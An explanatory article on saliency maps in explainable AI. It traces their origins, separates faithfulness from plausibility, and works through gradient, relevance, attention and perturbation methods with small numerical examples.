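# Saliency maps as explanations of image-based AI systems, and their use to understand and correct them

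## What is a saliency map, and what is it supposed to tell us?

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input image that scores each region by its influence on a model's output. The model is usually a neural network that labels the contents of a photograph or selects actions based on the images on a screen. These networks don't give reasons for their outputs. Saliency maps are among the most common tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand how these models work.

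Zeiler and Fergus (2013) produced an early saliency map in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Their network correctly labelled a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. They then moved a grey square across the whole photograph and recorded the probability that the network gave to "Pomeranian" at each position. The label stayed the same for most positions. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". Plotting the probability for each position of the square gives a map on which the face stands out as an area of low probability. Most maps today use bright or red colours for the regions with the most influence.

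A bright patch over the face means only that, for this network, this photograph and the label "Pomeranian", hiding that region lowers the probability more than hiding other regions does. It does not show that the network has anything like the concept of a face, or that it would depend on the face in another photograph. The dark regions may also affect the network's output. The ball, for example, is evidence for a rival label, and there is no obvious way to see that from a map for "Pomeranian" alone.

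This procedure, called occlusion, is one of two origins of the modern saliency map. The other came a month later, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used calculus instead of a moving square to rank an image's pixels by their influence on a class's score. They warned that a map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, so a bright region is not an outline of the object. The aim has changed little since then. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still describes it as identifying the regions that most influence the output.

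### Images, networks and agents

To a computer, a colour photograph is an array of numbers. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image of 800 by 600 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which makes 1.44 million numbers. The simplest classifier has a separate set of weights for each class. To score a class, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The total is the class's raw score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to one.

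The lecture uses a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the logit is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The logit for "cat", which has different weights, is −96.8.

This small sum shows that "influence" has more than one meaning. The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when each input value changes slightly, and here it is the list of weights. The third pixel has the largest weight, so raising that pixel's value by one adds 2.1 to the score, but the second pixel contributes 300.3 of the 437.9 points. A map of sensitivity would highlight the third pixel and a map of contribution would highlight the second, and both would be correct. Methods that score the influence of each input are called attribution methods, and they differ partly in which of these quantities they measure.

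A neural network stacks many weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers, such as setting negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of examples well. A convolutional network, the kind used in most early work on saliency maps, applies the same small filters across the whole image. Zeiler and Fergus trained one with eight layers on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In such a network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so one cannot determine it from the weights alone. One can still compute the gradient at a given photograph, but it describes only the effect of small changes to that photograph.

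The choice of which output to explain also matters. A class's probability can rise because its own logit rose or because other classes' logits fell, so Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they generated images to show what a network had learned about a class.

Saliency maps can also be made for an agent, a system that acts repeatedly in an environment, for example by playing a video game from the images on the screen. Its policy, here a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Many agents also estimate value, the future reward they will collect from the present state. Others compute Q-values, which predict the future reward if the agent takes a given action now. Each of these outputs depends on the image, so each can have its own map. Greydanus and colleagues made separate maps for policy and value in their 2018 study of agents that play Atari games.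 The two maps can differ. For example, an enemy that will destroy the player's ship whatever the agent does should lower the value estimate, but it may not affect the choice of action.

### An older meaning of the word

Vision scientists used the term "saliency map" long before anyone applied it to classifiers. Itti and Koch (2001) trace it to a 1985 model by Koch and Ullman, in which the map records how conspicuous each point of a scene is. The best-known version, from *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998), computes 42 intermediate maps of local contrast in brightness, colour and orientation, merges them into one, and moves a simulated focus of attention to the highest point. In a street scene that Itti and colleagues show, the focus moves first to an orange telephone box. Researchers in this tradition often test their maps against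 recordings of where people look.

The older kind of saliency map shows what stands out in a picture, so it needs no classifier or label. From here on, "saliency map" means a map made for a particular output of a particular network, and it changes when either changes. A telephone box could be the most eye-catching thing in a street and still have no influence on a network's decision to label the scene "traffic light".

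### Faithful maps and plausible maps

People tend to judge a saliency map by whether it seems reasonable, but a map can seem reasonable without being correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

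Suppose a network recognises Pomeranians by the lawn they usually stand on. A map that highlights the dog's face would be plausible but unfaithful, while many viewers would take a faithful map, which highlights the grass, for a malfunction. Some measures of map quality would also give the map of the face a higher score. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes several that count how many of the pixels marked as important fall inside a region a person has drawn around the object, and warns that the more reasonable-looking map may misrepresent the features the model uses.

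The way people read maps may make this worse. According to *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), viewers compare a map with the regions they would mark for each possible label, and infer the label that fits best. In one trial, people who saw only the image tended to think that the AI had answered "toaster", while seeing the map shifted viewers towards "quill", the AI's actual answer. This inference works when the model relies on roughly the same regions as a person would, so it would fail with the lawn network.

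Helping users make better decisions does not prove that a saliency map is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers therefore need separate experiments to test whether maps help people and whether they are faithful.

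An explanation cannot be completely faithful to a model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly. Jacovi and Goldberg draw the milder conclusion that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task. They also note that heatmaps assume the parts of an input contribute independently. When this assumption fails, the map can mislead. For example, if a network needs just one of a dog's eyes to produce the label, hiding either eye alone doesn't change the output, so both eyes stay dark on an occlusion map.

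### Where, but not what or why

Even a faithful map leaves out much of what a person would expect from an explanation. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, computed a map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The head was the brightest part, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map did not show whether the colour or the shape of these marks mattered, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. Maps for other birds also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body. When the researchers traced influence through individual channels inside the network, each of which responded to a pattern they could recognise, they found that the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage.

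A network classified portraits of three people as aged 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and each saliency map highlighted the area around the eyes. The network's channels suggested different evidence for each: large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest. The researchers named these patterns by looking at sample images, so some interpretation remains. But the ordinary saliency maps gave viewers almost no way to tell the three cases apart.

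Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The highlighted locations therefore do not explain why the network favoured one label over the other.

Researchers need a different kind of experiment to learn which properties of an image a network uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one property at a time across whole images and measured how much accuracy networks kept. They shuffled the pieces of a six-by-six grid to break up local shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. A standard ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, kept 92% of its accuracy without colour and 80% with reduced texture, but only 28% with local shape broken up. Human participants kept 76% in that last condition. A ResNet-50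 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%, so the network's design alone does not determine how much it depends on local shape. The researchers acknowledge that shuffling also adds artificial edges, which may confuse a network for other reasons. The 28% may therefore overstate the standard network's reliance on shape.

These results are evidence against an influential 2019 claim by Geirhos and colleagues that such networks rely mainly on texture. An ordinary saliency map could not have settled the question, because the texture and the outline of a dog's head occupy the same pixels. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture. A bright patch may therefore mean different things in different fields.

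Observers have even more room to guess when the system is an agent, because they are watching behaviour unfold. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed how researchers use such maps and found that researchers read bright regions as concepts, such as "ball", and relations between regions as behaviours, such as "aiming". The methods that produce the maps cannot represent either. This limitation persists despite many newer techniques. *SketchXplain* (2026) still objects that maps direct attention to regions without giving their meaning, and offers sketches as an alternative.

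### The question behind the map

Some of the confusion arises because the questions users ask differ from the ones the methods answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions users ask about a map along two axes. The first is whether the user has an alternative in mind ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?") or not ("Why husky?"). The second is how broad the category is ("Why husky?" or "Why dog?"). Users can combine the two, as in "Why a sports car and not another kind of car?"

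The question "Why husky?" calls for a map of the husky score, "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" for a map of the husky score minus the shih-tzu score, and "Why dog?" for a map of the sum of all dog breeds' scores. The answers can differ considerably. For example, fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be useless for telling a dog from a cat. In a gradient map of the difference between two scores, pixels that affect both scores equally cancel out, which is what a viewer of Rudin's husky and flute example would need. Most commonly used methods explain only the score of a single class.

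Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to the other questions and tested five of them on each of four networks. The maps scored much higher on questions about broad groups than on questions that compared one class with its close relatives. With a ResNet-50 and standard photographs, the best method scored 46.2 on the broad questions and 5.4 on the narrow ones. Elisha and colleagues infer that broad categories are easier to explain faithfully. That is plausible, but the two scores come from different formulas, so the size of the gap means little.

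### Three uses

*RISE* (2018), which introduced another method based on masking parts of an image, says it was unclear how neural networks come to a decision, how certain they are, when people can trust them and when people have to correct them. Such concerns lead to three uses for saliency maps, each with its own standard of success.

The most general use of saliency maps is to help people understand a model. If the maps convey how the model works, people who have studied them should not only feel that they understand it but also be better at forward prediction, which means predicting the model's output on a new input.

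For the more specific task of finding faults, a map should expose a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, like the lawn under the Pomeranian. The map should reveal the shortcut to someone who does not already suspect it.

The most ambitious use of saliency maps is to correct a model. People mark the regions the model should or should not rely on, and training uses those marks. This use most needs the map to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network uses. If it isn't, training could move the map's bright patch from the grass to the dog while the network still relied on the grass.

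## How are maps computed from a network's gradients and activations?

The methods in this section compute maps from a network's gradients, its activations (the values its units take for a given image), or both. Each method has a defect that another is meant to fix, and a small example shows most of these defects.

Suppose a network's output depends on two patches of an image. Let x1 be 1 if the first patch is present and 0 if absent, and define x2 the same way for the second patch. The output is min(1, x1 + x2), the sum capped at 1. When both patches are present, the output is 1, though either patch alone would have been enough. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this function to show how attribution methods fail. The paper's network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), where ReLU sets negative values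 to zero, and the output is 1 − h.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues treat the network as if it were a linear classifier in the immediate neighbourhood of one photograph. Near that photograph, the logit is roughly w · x + b, where x is the list of pixel values and w is the gradient. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, starts at the output and multiplies the rates of change of successive layers until it reaches the pixels. A colour pixel has three gradients, one per colour value, and the map shows the largest of the three, ignoring signs:

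M(pixel) = max over colours of |∂S/∂x(pixel, colour)|

Here S is the logit of the class. In a 2013 competition, Simonyan and colleagues used such maps to draw boxes around objects. Using a network trained only on image labels, they had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Gradients evidently carry some information about where an object is.

In the two-patch example, however, the gradient is 0 for both patches. The sum is 2, so a slight change to either patch leaves the sum above the cap and the output at 1. The map is blank even though the two patches together produce the whole output. This defect is called saturation. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value, a common variant, doesn't help, since 1 × 0 is 0.

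The other defect is noise. Plain gradient maps of photographs are full of bright specks that seem unrelated to the object.

### Two ways to clean up the noise

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative backward signals, so only paths through units that raise the score contribute to the map. For example, if a unit's input was 5 and the signal arriving from the layer above is −3, ordinary backpropagation passes on −3 and guided backpropagation passes on 0.

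The resulting pictures are very sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues say that the method computes an "imputed" version of the gradient, not the true one. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that, as a result, the guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look nearly identical for a photograph of a cat and a dog. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes a related failure, discussed in a later section: the maps stay the same when random weights replace those of the later layers. The method also doesn't solve saturation. In the two-patch network, guided backpropagation would block the signal reaching the hidden unit both because the unit is off and because the signal is negative (−1).

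SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages instead. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a photograph by an amount too small to see and found that the gradient at a single pixel swung widely, while the network's label stayed correct. If the gradient at one exact image is so erratic, an average over nearby images may be more informative. The method adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map M for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

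SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. No one knew what the correct map was, so they judged the results by eye, on 200 images, and could not rule out that the specks in a plain gradient map mark scattered pixels that really do matter to the network.

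The averaging also adds some noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that random noise pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, and finds traces of this in almost every SmoothGrad map. The two patches also still score almost zero. With noise of 0.2 on each patch value, about two copies in 10,000 have a sum below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.0002.

Some of the noise comes from how the network was trained. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their input. On a set of clothing pictures, a measure of how strongly the plain gradient concentrates on a few pixels rose from 0.54 to 0.74, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 89.9% to 79.9%. The maps also became less stable in one respect, changing more for a given change in the logits. Blurring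 the activations inside the network recovered part of that stability. So a speckled map can accurately reflect a network's erratic gradients, and smoothing the map afterwards hides them.

### Integrated gradients

Saturation arises because the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline, an image that stands for "no information" and is usually black, and runs in a straight line to the real photograph, which gradually brightens into view. For pixel i, with baseline b and output F:

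IG(i) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

In the two-patch example the baseline is (0, 0). At a fraction t of the way along the path, both patches have the value t, so their sum is 2t. The gradient for each patch is 1 until t reaches 0.5, where the sum reaches the cap, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the patch's change from the baseline, 1 − 0, gives each patch a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and a user can check that the scores add up to nearly the difference in outputs.

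The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline were (1, 0), with the first patch already present, the output would be 1 along the whole path, so both patches would score 0. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, because x_i − b_i is 0. If a network correctly recognised a black ball on a white background, the ball would therefore be dark on the map.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms, properties that they think any attribution method should have. Two of these are that networks with the same output for every input should get the same map, and that input variables with identical roles and values should get equal scores. They prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a path, only the one that uses a straight line satisfies the second axiom. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that several other sets of axioms lead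 to the same formula, but that each set fixes in advance which kinds of method and path to consider. The axioms also leave some cases open. For the function min(x1, x2) with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, integrated gradients assign all of the attribution to x1, while averaging over the orders in which the variables could be switched on assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

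*DeepLIFT*, Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, also uses a baseline but needs only a single backward pass instead of many steps. It compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes the differences back through the network. The two patches again get 0.5 each.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than integrated gradients and treats the output as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the class's score and divide it among the units of the layer below, then divide each unit's share again, until it reaches the pixels. If unit i adds z_ij to the input of unit j, and the total input of j is z_j, the basic rule is:

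R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

A unit that supplied 30% of the input receives 30% of the relevance. For the linear "dog" classifier in the previous section, the rule returns exactly the terms of the sum, including 300.3 points for the second pixel. The constant also receives a share, so some relevance is not assigned to any pixel.

When z_j is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator, which absorbs some relevance. The other treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that sum to 1.

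The basic rule fails again on the two patches. The hidden unit is at 0, so it contributes nothing to the output 1 − 0, and the rule assigns all the relevance to the constant 1. Shrikumar and colleagues explain that this happens because the original rules, apart from the adjustments for small denominators, amount to multiplying the gradient by the input.

Treating positive contributions separately (α = 1, β = 0) can give different maps for two networks that have the same output for every combination of patches. In the network above, the patches still get 0. Two hidden units can compute the same function, as ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). With both patches present, this is 2 − 1 = 1. Only the first unit contributes positively, so it receives all the relevance and passes on 0.5 to each patch.

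Sundararajan and colleagues regard such dependence on the wiring as a basic flaw. It is one if the map is meant to show how the output responds to the image, because the map should then be the same for both networks. But if the map is meant to be faithful to each network's inner workings, the two maps can reasonably differ. Even so, a user of LRP has to choose a rule for each layer, and the choice can turn a blank map into a full one.

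### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

The methods so far score individual pixels. Another family starts from the last convolutional layer, where each feature map is a coarse grid of how strongly one learned pattern appears at each location. Selvaraju and colleagues expect this layer to offer the best compromise between recognising object parts and preserving their locations.

Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which requires a network that averages each feature map into one number and computes the logit as a weighted sum of those numbers. Adding up the feature maps with the same weights before averaging gives a map whose average is the logit. Most networks do not have this structure, and those that do may be less accurate. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, converting the VGG-16 network to this structure raised its classification error from 30.38% to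 33.40%.

Grad-CAM removes the restriction by taking the weights from gradients. For each feature map A_k, it averages the gradient of the class's logit y over all positions, and uses the average as the weight:

weight_k = mean over positions of ∂y/∂A_k

map = ReLU(Σ weight_k × A_k)

If two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid have weights 0.5 and −0.25, the pattern in the second map counts against the class because its weight is negative.

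| Position | First map | Second map | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top left square lights up. The other three are dark for different reasons. The top right contains evidence against the class, the bottom left contains evidence for and against it that cancels out, and the bottom right contains no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues include the final ReLU to keep only the regions that support the class. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted other objects too.

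The example also shows why Grad-CAM maps are coarse. The map has only as many squares as each feature map, here four. In VGG-16 the grid is 14 by 14, so each square covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. Software then stretches the grid smoothly over the photograph, which gives the resulting blob its soft outline.

Grad-CAM separates classes well. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, its two maps highlight different animals. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail such as the cat's stripes, though Shrikumar and colleagues object that the product has the same faults as guided backpropagation. Saturation also remains a problem. If x1 and x2 are two positions in a feature map, their gradients are 0, so the weight is 0 and the map is blank.

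### What changes for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers. Each layer updates every token with information from the others. Attention weights, which sum to one for each token, determine how much information it receives from each of the others. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads, which it applies in parallel. Many of these models add a classification token, which collects the information used by the classifier.

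*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) argues against using the classification token's attention weights as a saliency map, even though they form a grid over the image, because a token can receive high attention without mattering to the final class. An attention weight sets how much of a token's content is passed on, but the effect on the logit also depends on what that content is and what later layers do with it. Skip connections also carry a token's old content past the attention step, and after the first layer a token no longer contains information from only its own patch.

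Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), deals with the mixing. In the form that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses, it averages the attention matrix A of each layer over the heads, combines it with the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

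Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

rollout = Â(last layer) × … × Â(first layer)

Suppose that in the first of two layers the token for patch 1 attends entirely to patch 2, while the classification token attends only to itself. In the second layer the classification token attends entirely to patch 1, so that layer's raw attention puts all the weight on patch 1. Rollout, however, treats half of patch 1's token as having come from patch 2 in the first layer. It assigns a weight of 0.5 to the classification token and 0.25 to each patch.

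*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) criticises rollout for ignoring skip connections. This is unfair to Abnar and Zuidema, who added extra weights to represent those connections. However, the weights assume that the skip connection always contributes half, which may be far from what a given layer does. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the tokens change. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that rollout agrees with gradient-based scores better than raw attention does. This is mild support, since gradients also have faults. A more serious limitation is that rollout does not use the logits, so an image's maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same.

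Chefer, Gur and Wolf make the map specific to a class in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). They compute an LRP-style relevance for each attention weight and multiply it by the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that weight. They discard negative products, average over the heads and combine the layers much as rollout does. A simpler version from 2021 uses the attention weights in place of the relevance scores. *In Transformer We Trust?* reproduces pictures in which this method isolates the right object while rollout and Grad-CAM highlight unrelated regions, but the pictures come from Chefer and colleagues, so they are weak evidence. Multiplying by a gradient also brings back the saturation problem, because the score is 0 wherever the logit is flat.

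Attention poses another problem for full LRP in transformers. Bach and colleagues' rules assume that a unit adds up separate contributions from the units below. But attention multiplies the attention weights by the content of the tokens, and both depend on the image, so there is no obvious way to divide the relevance between them. Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the attention weights as fixed numbers during the backward pass, so the step becomes an ordinary weighted sum. *AttnLRP* (2024), by Achtibat and colleagues, also sends relevance back through the calculation of the weights.

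### Vision-language models

Many current systems process image and text tokens in the same transformer and write an answer word by word. A map is then computed for the logit of one word, so each word of the answer can have its own map. The words of the question also influence this logit, but a heatmap over the image cannot show their influence. Chefer and colleagues extended their method in 2021 to models in which text and image tokens attend to each other.

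Rollout transfers badly to these models. *AtMan* (2023) tried it on a model that generates text from images and found large false highlights on the last two image patches. This is probably because each token in such a model can attend only to earlier ones. Rollout's maps reached a precision of 43.6 and a recall of 1.3 when compared with objects that people had marked in photographs. *AtMan*'s method, which alters attention weights and observes the effect on the output, reached a precision of 65.5 and a recall of 13.7. Maps score higher when they cover the object, so these scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

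### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The old methods are still in use. Bhusal and colleagues describe the plain gradient and integrated gradients as especially popular. For transformers, Elisha and colleagues list rollout and both of Chefer and colleagues' methods in their study of the questions behind a map. They also list Iterated Integrated Attributions (2023), which integrates gradients through the network's inner layers as well as the input. Elisha and colleagues, who include Barkan, one of the method's inventors, call its results state of the art for both convolutional networks and transformers. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads in rollout, which otherwise count equally.

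LRP has become a component of larger methods. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines it with maps of where nameable concepts such as "yellow beak" appear. The combined maps work only for convolutional networks, because the tokens in a transformer's later layers don't correspond neatly to places in the image. *ConEx* leaves that problem open.

### Cost and access

A forward pass computes the output for one image, and a backward pass carries gradients or relevance back from it.

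| Method | Passes per map | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients at the input |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | A changed backward rule at every ReLU |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 of each | Gradients at the input |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Gradients at the input, and a baseline |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights and activations of every layer |
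| CAM | 1 forward | A particular final structure, often with retraining |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Activations and gradients at one layer |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | Attention weights of every layer |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 1 forward, 1 backward | Attention weights of every layer and their gradients |

Even the slowest of these methods is practical for a single photograph. Access to the network's gradients or activations is a harder constraint than speed. Someone who can use a model only through an online service that returns labels or probabilities cannot apply these methods, and must instead change the image and observe how the output changes.

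## How are maps computed by changing the image?

Perturbation methods change part of an image, run the model again and record how the output changes. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that these methods work on any agent without adjustment because they need only its inputs and outputs.

### Hiding one region at a time

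Zeiler and Fergus's moving grey square is the simplest of these methods. The user chooses the size of the square, how far it moves at each step and what colour it is. The score of each position is the drop in the output:

score(region) = f(image) − f(image with the region replaced)

For a comparison, *RISE* moved a square 64 pixels wide across the image 8 pixels at a time. In a photograph 224 pixels wide and high, the square has 21 positions in each direction, so one map takes 441 queries. A smaller square gives a finer map but needs more queries. Hiding every pixel separately would take 50,176 queries, and *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) gives a time of up to several hours per image for such a map.

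Occlusion measures how much each part of an image affects the network's output, and the part with the largest effect may not be the one that causes the strongest activity inside the network. For a photograph of a car, Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

On the two-patch function from the previous section, min(1, x1 + x2), occlusion fails as it did with the dog's two eyes. Hiding either patch leaves the output at 1, so both patches score 0. Hiding both would lower the output to 0, but a small square cannot cover two patches that are far apart. Hiding one region at a time therefore misses evidence that appears more than once. Photographs often contain such evidence, for example the wheels of a car or several animals of the same kind.

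### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which hides several regions of the image at once. LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. It makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the original model's output from which superpixels are visible. Copies that resemble the original image get more weight in the fit, and a setting called the kernel width determines how much more. Each superpixel's coefficient is its score on the map.

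The user also chooses the segmentation algorithm, the fill colour, the number of copies and how many superpixels to display. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) say in *Inpainting Insights* that 1,000 copies are typical. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network, while Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds for a later version of the network on a modern graphics processor.

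With two patches, there are four possible copies. The output is 0 when both patches are hidden and 1 in the other three cases. If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives each patch 0.5. If instead the whole image has a weight of 1, each copy with one patch hidden has 0.5, and the copy with both hidden has 0.1, each patch gets 0.2. A narrower kernel brings the scores closer to the 0 that occlusion gives. The kernel width therefore determines how much of the duplicated evidence appears on the map, but it has no obviously correct value.

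Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model will fit well if the network is highly non-linear even near the original image. They also note that superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole image.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to models under the name SHAP. For an image, the players are regions. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) defines the payoff v(S) as the class's logit when the regions in S keep their pixels and a fixed baseline replaces the rest. The score of region i is the average change in v when region i appears, over all the orders in which the n regions could appear:

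φ_i = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The payoff here is the output of the function, and the two patches can appear in two orders. Patch 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if it appears first, and adds nothing if it appears second, because the output is already 1. Its average contribution is 0.5, and patch 2 also gets 0.5. Integrated gradients gave the same scores.

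Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that give each region a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole output, absent regions score 0, and a region's score never falls when the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every combination of regions. With its usual weights, LIME lacks the first property. In the example where each patch got 0.2, the fitted model predicts 1.07 for the whole image, although the true output is 1.

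Exact Shapley values require the output for every combination of regions, which takes 16,384 queries for 14 regions and more than a quadrillion for 50. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP approximates them from a sample of combinations, using LIME's regression with different weights. A copy with k of n regions visible has the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from n. The weight is infinite for the full image and the fully masked one, which forces the fit to match both exactly. Researchers are still developing faster estimators, but *ShapleyOG* (2026) tests them on image models with only 14 or 16 regions, so each region is a large piece of the photograph.

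### RISE

*RISE* uses random masks and needs no superpixels. The software switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random amount. It multiplies the photograph by this mask, which dims the hidden parts to zero, and queries the model. After N masks, the score of a pixel is:

S(pixel) = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(image × M_i) × M_i(pixel)

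M_i(pixel) is the value of mask i at that pixel, and E[M] is the average of that value over the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) ignores the smoothing and describes the score more simply, as the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

In the two-patch example, the output is 1 whenever either patch is visible, so both patches score 1. A third patch with no influence scores 0.75, because only one of the four equally likely combinations of the first two patches hides both. The patches with duplicated evidence therefore stand out, but only the differences between scores are meaningful.

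The *RISE* experiments used 4,000 random masks for the VGG-16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Because the masks are random, some maps are noisy, especially when objects differ in size.

### A learned mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest mask that destroys the class's score. They minimise:

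λ × (amount hidden) + f(masked image)

In the example, the quantity to be minimised is 1 with nothing hidden, λ + 1 with one patch hidden and 2λ with both hidden. If λ is below 0.5, the best mask hides both patches. The paper also describes the reverse search, for the smallest part of the image that preserves the score. That search would need only one of the two patches, and the formula doesn't favour either one.

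The search follows gradients for 300 steps, so it needs more than query access. Saturation can also stall it. In the two-patch example, a search that began at the full image would never start hiding anything. Fong and Vedaldi instead begin with a circular mask large enough to remove 99% of the score.

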